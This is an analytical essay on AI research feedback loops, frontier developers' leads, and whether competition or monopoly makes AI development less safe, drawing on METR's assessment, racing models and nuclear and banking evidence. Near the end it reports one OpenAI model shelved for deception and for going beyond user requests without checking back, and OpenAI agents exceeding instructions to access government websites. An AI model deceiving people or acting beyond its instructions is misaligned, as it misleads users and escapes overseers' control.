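A developer can also gain from using its own models. Anthropic's engineers write most of their code with Claude, and some of that code goes into building the next Claude. In this research feedback loop, each better model speeds up the developer's work on the next. The loop doesn't depend on customers, so privacy terms don't restrict it, and a developer can run it with a model it has never released.

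Korinek and Vipra saw this loop as a possible route to monopoly. A developer that is slightly ahead has slightly better AI to do its research, so it pulls further ahead, until its rivals can't realistically catch up. This assumes that the leader gains more from its lead than its rivals gain from imitating it.

### A simple model of a lead

Let D be the lead, the time in months that a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose that each month

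change in D = a + βD − κD

Here a is the amount the leader gains regardless of the size of its lead, perhaps because it has more money. β is the extra lead it gains per month of existing lead, and κ is the fraction of the lead that followers make up by copying, hiring and learning. (This β is unrelated to the one in Sutton's model.) The model is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

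The lead stops changing when a = (κ − β)D. If β is smaller than κ, it therefore settles at

D = a/(κ − β)

If β is larger than κ, the lead grows without limit. The table starts from a lead of five months, with a = 0.4 and κ = 0.10.

| β | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.0 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 months |
| 0.08 | 8.2 months | 10.8 | 12.8 | 20 months |
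| 0.12 | 11.7 months | 20.2 | 31.0 | No limit |

When β is close to κ, a small change in either can determine whether a lead runs away or levels off. Yet the leads in the second and third cases differ by only 3.5 months after a year, a small gap compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of a lead. By the time outsiders could tell a runaway lead from one that will level off, the leader might be well over a year ahead.

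### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

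METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the cause isn't faster growth in training compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates these estimates into a pace of progress 1.7 times what it would be without AI's help.

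The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and models already score near the maximum on many of the tests. The estimate also depends on when the comparison starts. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, but linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so more than half of METR's comparison period came before it. Some of the later speed-up could therefore reflect a slow start, as METR acknowledges.

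Readers can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions make METR's conclusion harder to trust, but the stated reason for them suggests that Anthropic believes it has knowledge that would help its rivals catch up.

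METR's estimate also compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas β depends on how Anthropic compares with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. At face value, this would suggest that Anthropic was pulling away from the rest of the industry, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

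### More code, but how much more research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives some idea of the acceleration inside the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

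In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence, partly because of its framing and small sample, and because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

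The gap between code and research follows from Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose coding was half the job. Making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.8 times, and even instant coding couldn't do better than two. If AI makes 90% of the job eight times faster, the gain is 4.7 times. Anthropic has already met this problem, since its people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

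The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied this reasoning in reverse. If coding had been half the job and every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, engineers could at most have doubled their code output, but they produced eight times as much. Either AI has also sped up much of the other work, or a lot of the new code is code engineers wouldn't have bothered to write before. One participant said that AI let them try more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

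Choosing what to work on is still the models' weak point. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude seems useful for getting a researcher unstuck but much less reliable at improving on a good choice.

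Agents did better on a task where people had already chosen the question and the scoring method. Anthropic asked them how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and scored the answers by how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

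### Computing power as a limit

Human and AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this constraint to estimate how much faster the research staff must be working. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute and through better techniques. Call the growth rates from these two sources g_C and g_T. If progress doubles while g_C stays the same, better techniques have to supply all the extra growth, so g_T must rise by a factor of

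2 + g_C/g_T

That factor is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if techniques contributed twice as much. Next, assume that research depends equally on labour L and on computing for experiments K:

research speed = √(L × K)

Under the square-root formula, labour must become 6 to 9 times more productive to make research 2.5 to 3 times faster with the same computing. Cotra allows for more uncertainty and gets 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because techniques become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The rough agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff's is encouraging but proves little, because such reports are unreliable and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the formula.

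Computing limits the loop because, in the same formula, a tenfold increase in labour with K fixed makes research only 3.2 times faster. If experiments are harder to replace than the formula assumes, the gain is smaller still. Lorica reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

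Scarce computing power reduces β but doesn't necessarily help smaller developers. A rival with equally good AI but a quarter of the leader's computing power would do research at half the leader's speed. Its disadvantage would come mainly from having less money, which the model includes in *a*.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, further acceleration seems likely, and Anthropic either observes the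 doubling or expects it.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks, and its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't yet been met.

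On November 2, Anthropic wrote in the first amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Rijo reports. On November 10, it said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

The announcement is therefore a forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic made the announcement in a passage about risks, where it also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. This makes its decision not to wait for proof more understandable.

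Anthropic also appears to think it needs the loop to stay competitive. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. This is evidence that Anthropic believes in the loop, but not that the loop will favour Anthropic over anyone else.

### When rivals have the same loop

If the follower has the same AI-assisted research loop as the leader, the lead in months may stay the same rather than grow.

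Suppose developers A and B follow the same path, with B five months behind. A builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Five months later, B builds an equally good model and gets the same speedup. B reaches every later point on the path five months after A, however steep the path becomes. As long as each developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the loop adds nothing to β.

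The difference in capability does grow. If progress is twice as fast, a five-month lead equals ten months of progress at the old speed. Customers compare the models on sale today, so A could win a much larger share of the market with the same lead in months.

A could then use the extra revenue to buy more chips than B will have at the same stage, which would make β positive. The route to monopoly that Korinek and Vipra describe therefore probably depends on sales and computing power as well as research. This route would be weaker if customers were slow to switch or if B had a rich parent company.

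Several rivals do seem to have the loop. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces a joint statement that calls for ways to pace the automation of AI research and says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In China, researchers have built AscendGYM, a benchmark for using AI to write efficient low-level code for Huawei's chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark expects it to help China run its own loop. A benchmark is far from a working research operation, but better code would let Chinese developers do more with the chips they can get.

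METR estimates that Anthropic's research had already sped up by the third quarter of 2026, yet Anthropic did poorly against OpenAI that quarter. This is limited evidence against a runaway lead, because a company with one wouldn't normally fall behind.

### How followers catch up

The record since 2023 suggests that followers catch up quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had matched the best closed models after about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The averages probably differ partly because the first includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. The OECD found that models last only a few months on the price and quality frontier, which fits the same pattern, though a model can also lose its place there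 to a cheaper one.

Lags of this size suggest that κ has so far been larger than β, but they aren't enough to work out either number separately. In the illustrative model, a lead that has settled at seven months with a = 0.4 implies that κ − β is about 0.06, which could be 0.10 minus 0.04 or 0.20 minus 0.14. In the second case, a leader that slowed its followers by a third would reduce κ to 0.13, below β, and would have a runaway lead.

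Publication is one way for followers to catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek needed only to know that the approach worked, which any company reveals by selling the result. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's model on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published its method, which let other developers skip much of the trial and error.

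People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Most of the American frontier developers have their main offices in California, which doesn't enforce agreements not to join a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take the code, but will remember which experiments failed.

A third way is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so the accusation also serves its political aims. If exchanges average 2,000 tokens of output, 16 million would cost about $1.3 million at Claude Fable 5.2's current price, less than a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's yearly research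 budget. But a model trained on Claude's answers mostly learns to do what Claude can already do, so distillation is better for following a leader than for overtaking it.

How far such copying goes depends on how much of the leaders' advantage comes from secret techniques. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Techniques mattered more for smaller models, and a single company could produce two models whose efficiency differed more than fortyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements in technique help more in larger training runs, so small developers gain less from copying them.

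These findings suggest that followers mostly need money and chips, which would favour Google, Meta and SpaceXAI over a clever startup. But the findings may be going out of date. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. If AI is now finding better techniques much faster than people did, secrets will account for more of the leader's advantage than they did between 2022 and 2025.

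A leader's acceleration also makes published lags harder to interpret. Epoch AI's lags measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, while the lead in the model is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose the leader has doubled its research speed, and a follower now matches what the leader could do six months ago. The follower will need twelve months to reach where the leader is now if it works at the old speed, or six if its own research speeds up in the same way.

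### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public comparisons leave out developers' internal models, but METR had data on some of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

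If a leader keeps each model private for three months and a follower releases immediately, a public lag of five months means a real lag of eight. If both wait three months, the public lag is accurate. The developer with the best public model may also not have the best private one. Outsiders therefore can't correct the published figures without knowing how long each developer waits.

Withholding a model also slows the followers, who can't distil it, study it or use it in their own research. In the illustrative model with β at 0.08, the lead settles at 20 months when κ is 0.10, but would never settle if secrecy reduced κ to 0.07.

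But a model that stays inside the company earns nothing from customers. Anthropic would find it hard to meet its computing commitments if it held back its best model while OpenAI sold a better one than Anthropic had on sale. Google could afford to wait much longer. A leader is most likely to keep its best model for research when its second-best is still better than anything its rivals sell, and the public rankings would then show only a small part of its lead.

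## Whether more competition makes AI development less safe

A developer that is eight months ahead can spend two of them testing a model and still release it before any rival has one as good. If its nearest rival is only two weeks behind, it would lose its lead by running the same tests. Many people who worry about AI therefore think that development would be safer with fewer developers. Evidence from AI companies and other industries supports part of this argument, but the distance between the leaders seems to matter more than the number of firms, and a developer without rivals has its own reasons to be careless.

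### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work takes time, money and computing power that a developer could use to improve its model.
2. A developer with a comfortable lead can afford this work without losing its position.
3. More rivals, or closer ones, shrink the lead.
4. Competition therefore makes developers do less safety work.

Premise 1 isn't true of all safety work. A coding agent that deletes customers' files is both dangerous and hard to sell, so fixing it pays for itself. The argument applies to precautions that mostly benefit people who aren't customers, such as testing whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. And even if a leader has room to be careful, as premise 2 holds, it might prefer to use its lead to increase profits or get further ahead.

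### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

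For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3 scores 0.4, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Two other quantities affect how tempted a team is to skimp on safety. The first, µ, reflects how much teams differ in capability. When µ is large, skimping rarely changes who wins. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

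Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

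se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

with s capped at 1. More teams mean less safety because a team with one chance in five of winning has little reason to protect a victory it probably won't get.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1)

so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its margin over the second team. With any more safety than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. This is premise 2 in its purest form, since the leader can be exactly as safe as its lead allows. The average margin is µ/(n + 1), which halves when the number of teams goes from two to five.

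The table gives the probability of disaster from these formulas at the highest enmity, e = 1.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows: 2 teams | 5 teams | Each knows its own: 2 teams | 5 teams | Everyone knows all: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 33% | 67% | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 8% | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 10% | 22% |

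Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, often by a wide margin. The exception is the bottom row, where each team knows only its own capability. There, only weak teams take risks, and when capability matters a lot, the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

Knowledge about capabilities also raises the risk. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when each team knows its own or every team knows them all. Which of those two kinds of knowledge is riskier can vary. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows them all. The model covers only information about capability, so it doesn't imply that all secrecy is good, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust.

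"Racing to the Precipice" suggests encouraging teams to merge, but lowering enmity, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, can improve safety as much as a merger. If capability and skimping on safety can affect a team's chances equally (µ = 1) and enmity is 0.2, five teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as an AI disaster. A company that would lose sales but survive if a rival won should have an enmity well below 1. A company that expects the winner to control the future or misuse the AI might have an enmity close to 1.

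### What later work changes

The model has one race and one prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that lasts many rounds. Teams that ignore safety avoid its cost and move faster in every round, but they risk setting themselves back. If the goal is a few rounds away, the reckless teams tend to win. If it is far away, the benefits teams collect along the way matter more, and under some conditions society does better when teams take more risks, because caution delays those benefits. This suggests that competition is most dangerous when developers believe they are close to a decisive breakthrough, as several now believe they are with automating research.

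The effect of competition on safety also depends on whether developers gain by racing. People who favour racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does, though both would be better off going slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that description in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing may not be in a developer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and raises risks that the racer shares. If they are right, a developer would be willing to slow down once it trusted its rivals to do the same. Their argument is most convincing for disasters that would hit everyone, and less convincing to a developer that thinks the danger is small.

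*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices gave faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitude to risk didn't fully explain who chose unsafe development; early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered.

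This supports the idea that close rivalry encourages risk-taking, at least among people playing a game. It doesn't show that five rivals behave worse than two, since every race had two participants.

This work is of little help in predicting how a monopolist would behave. In Armstrong's model, a single team has nobody to beat and therefore chooses complete safety. The model assumes that competition is the only reason to hurry, but real monopolists have others. Anthropic, for example, would still have to pay for its computing contracts if all its rivals disappeared.

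### More developers, more chances of failure

More developers could also be more dangerous without any of them cutting corners. Suppose each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five and 33% with twenty. The 2% is only an illustration.

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar methods, hire from one another and sometimes train on each other's outputs. If one shared flaw accounted for all the risk, twenty developers would be no more likely to have a catastrophe than one. As an intermediate case, suppose a flaw affecting every developer has a 1% chance of occurring, and each developer's own separate risk brings its total to 2%.

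| Developers | Independent failures | Partly shared | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

Shared flaws are a serious disadvantage, though, because they make every developer fail at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI. That defence needs at least one developer whose models still work as intended.

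The calculation also applies only to risks that each developer adds, such as training a model with dangerous goals or letting someone steal its weights. Misuse depends more on how many people use AI and how good the safeguards are. If five equally careful firms divide the same customers among them, total misuse needn't rise, although a criminal can try the other four firms if one refuses.

Developers also differ in how cautious they are, so a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 were far from the frontier, so few should count in the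 formula today. A careless developer adds to the risk once it has a model with dangerous capabilities, whether it built the model or downloaded the weights.

### How a monopoly could be less safe

A monopolist's customers can't punish it by moving to a rival. Because AI has more than one seller, Spellbook could move its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, and a company whose AI agent had leaked its records could do the same. If there were only one seller, that company would have to put up with the leaks or stop using AI.

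But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will leave a developer whose agent makes unauthorised payments, but probably won't ask whether the same model could help somebody create a virus. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses customers, liability law and regulation as ordinary reasons for a company to make its products safe, but argues that competitive pressure could still lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. So competition seems likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers can observe and will pay for, and may reduce other kinds.

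Rivals also find each other's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A monopolist can hire outside testers, but those testers can't look to a comparable model for examples of better safeguards. Employees who think the monopolist is being reckless also can't move to a rival, so they have to leave the field if they quit.

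A single developer would also be a single point of failure. If all hospitals, banks and government offices ran on one model, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. With three developers, some customers could switch to another model while the flawed model's developer fixed it, if they had prepared to switch and the other models didn't have the same flaw.

The most hopeful reason to want rivals is that they compete on reputation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei heads the company that would benefit most from this account, and he offers no data. The mechanism is plausible, but it works only for practices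 that job candidates and customers can see. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on others' practices when it leads, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. One is OpenAI, whose April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

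Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but will try to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

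The two lists differ greatly where precautions are expensive. Under the industry recommendations, developers of AI that can dramatically accelerate research should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use stolen model weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own commitments are to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour and publish reports. These measures are substantial, but they don't include a promise to have that argument ready. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research-acceleration threshold, so the difference already affects its conduct.

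City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models no longer applies if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. That makes something close to premise 2 company policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

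These policies are good evidence that companies consider their rivals when they decide what to promise. They are weaker evidence of how competition affects what companies do, because a company that wanted to spend less on safety for other reasons could also use its rivals as an excuse.

Conditional promises are more likely to fail as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer maintains a burdensome precaution only while all the others do, and each has a 5% chance of dropping it for reasons of its own. The chance that the precaution survives is 90% with two developers, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. That chance would be higher if developers ignored defections by small firms that posed little danger.

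### Two companies that held back

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, which is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions.

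A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Stopping training usually sets a developer back more, since it can also delay later models.

OpenAI made these decisions while it was losing money heavily and selling less than Anthropic, so competition doesn't force a company to release everything it builds. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Paying customers notice deception and unauthorised actions. The company had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. It also had a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, and it was selling a successor to the shelved model by early December, so customers waited two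 months at most.

Anthropic then acted unilaterally, despite its reluctance to promise that it would. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic gives up sales during the pause, but the pause doesn't by itself stop it from using new models for research. The company could therefore fall behind in the market while its lead in unreleased models grew.

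Both companies acted while industry leaders were calling for a slower pace, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined those calls. Each could reasonably hope that the other wouldn't take full advantage. Neither case shows what either company would do if a rival unwilling to slow down were about to overtake it.

### Nuclear plants that entered the market

AI companies have too short a record to properly test whether competition makes them less safe, but other dangerous industries have become more competitive. Starting in the late 1990s, deregulation led American utilities to sell 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and critics expected them to neglect safety.

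In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. For example, if incidents fell by 0.3 a year at sold reactors and 0.1 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be 0.2 fewer incidents a year. After the sales, Hausman found less radiation exposure among workers and fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

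The plants also ran more. Hausman (2014) cites a finding by Davis and Wolfram that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The likely explanation is that accidents cost the new owners money, while a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about them. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million in sales each day it is idle.

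The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Whether safety improved remains uncertain, but neither analysis supports the fear that deregulation would make it worse.

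Nuclear plants differ from AI developers in ways that make this result less reassuring. A nuclear operator gains nothing by generating power before its rivals, and a regulator can shut down its plant. Hausman thinks the result depends on that regulator and might not hold for a plant nearing permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. An AI developer running out of money could be in a similar position. The sales also put the reactors under fewer owners, so they tested the effect of market prices more than that of having more competitors. The records cover minor incidents, which may be a poor guide to the chance of a meltdown.

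### Banks with less to lose

Banking is closer to AI in that much of the cost of a bank's failure falls on other people. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition makes banks reckless by reducing the future profits they would lose if they failed. Suppose a risky loan would earn a bank $10 million but bring a 5% chance of bankruptcy. A bank expecting $300 million in future profits stands to lose $15 million on average, so it turns the loan down. If competition cuts those profits to $100 million, the expected loss is only $5 million and the bank makes the loan.

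Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, who evidently considered them safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that market power could instead make banks less safe. A bank without competitors charges higher interest on loans, which pushes its borrowers into riskier projects and makes them more likely to default.

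Late nineteenth-century American banking law inadvertently created an unusually clean test of how competition affects risk-taking. A new national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares similar towns on either side of this threshold. Where it was cheaper to start a bank, banks lent more and local economies grew faster, but the banks also took more risks and were more likely to fail. Federal deposit insurance didn't exist yet, so it can't explain the risk-taking.

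The wider evidence is much less clear. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship between competition and stability on average. The estimates differed partly because researchers measured both in different ways. The study of small towns provides better evidence of cause and effect, but a frontier developer is very different from a small-town bank in 1890. Banking research shows that competition can increase risk, but gives little reason to think it always does.

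### When rivals make developers less careful

Premise 1 holds mainly for precautions that protect outsiders. Customers reward a developer for an obedient and reliable agent, but someone else has to give the developer a reason to pay for tests and security that customers never see. A regulator that can block a release could provide that reason, as the nuclear regulator does for nuclear operators, and competition would then be much less dangerous.

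Premise 2 is plausible but limited. A lead gives a developer time it could spend on safety but doesn't make it do so. Anthropic's conditional policy is the best evidence that this time matters. The prospect of future profits probably encourages caution too, as it does for banks. The most worrying competitor is therefore one that is slightly behind, short of money and convinced that the next breakthrough will decide which firm wins.

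Premise 3 holds for close rivals but not for distant ones. If the second developer is two weeks behind, the leader has almost no lead, and adding a twentieth developer a year behind doesn't change that. Two firms can therefore race harder than ten if they are closer together. A merger between the top two would lengthen the lead, but a merger between two stragglers would barely affect it.

If developers' failures are independent, having fewer developers lowers the overall risk, but only if those that remain stay careful. If each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, going from five developers to two lowers the overall chance from 9.6% to 4%. That benefit disappears if the remaining two become careless enough to have a 4.9% chance each, or if a monopolist has a 9.6% chance. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the case for having fewer developers depends heavily on who would oversee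 those that remain.

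## Safety institutions for one dominant firm

A regulator that oversees only one frontier developer depends heavily on that company, which employs most of the people who understand the models and holds most of the evidence about them. The government probably also relies on the company's products.

This dependence weakens the regulator's strongest threat, which is to shut the company down. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if

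pH > C

where p is the chance of a disaster that a shutdown would prevent, H is the harm it would do, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose the regulator sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If a month without the company's models would cost hospitals, banks and everyone else $50 billion, the regulator will leave them running, and the company knows it. If customers could move to a rival, C might be only $5 billion and the threat would be believable. The numbers are invented, but they show why a monopoly's regulator needs smaller penalties that it could bear to impose, such as delaying a new model while the old ones stay on sale.

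### Regulating a monopoly like a utility

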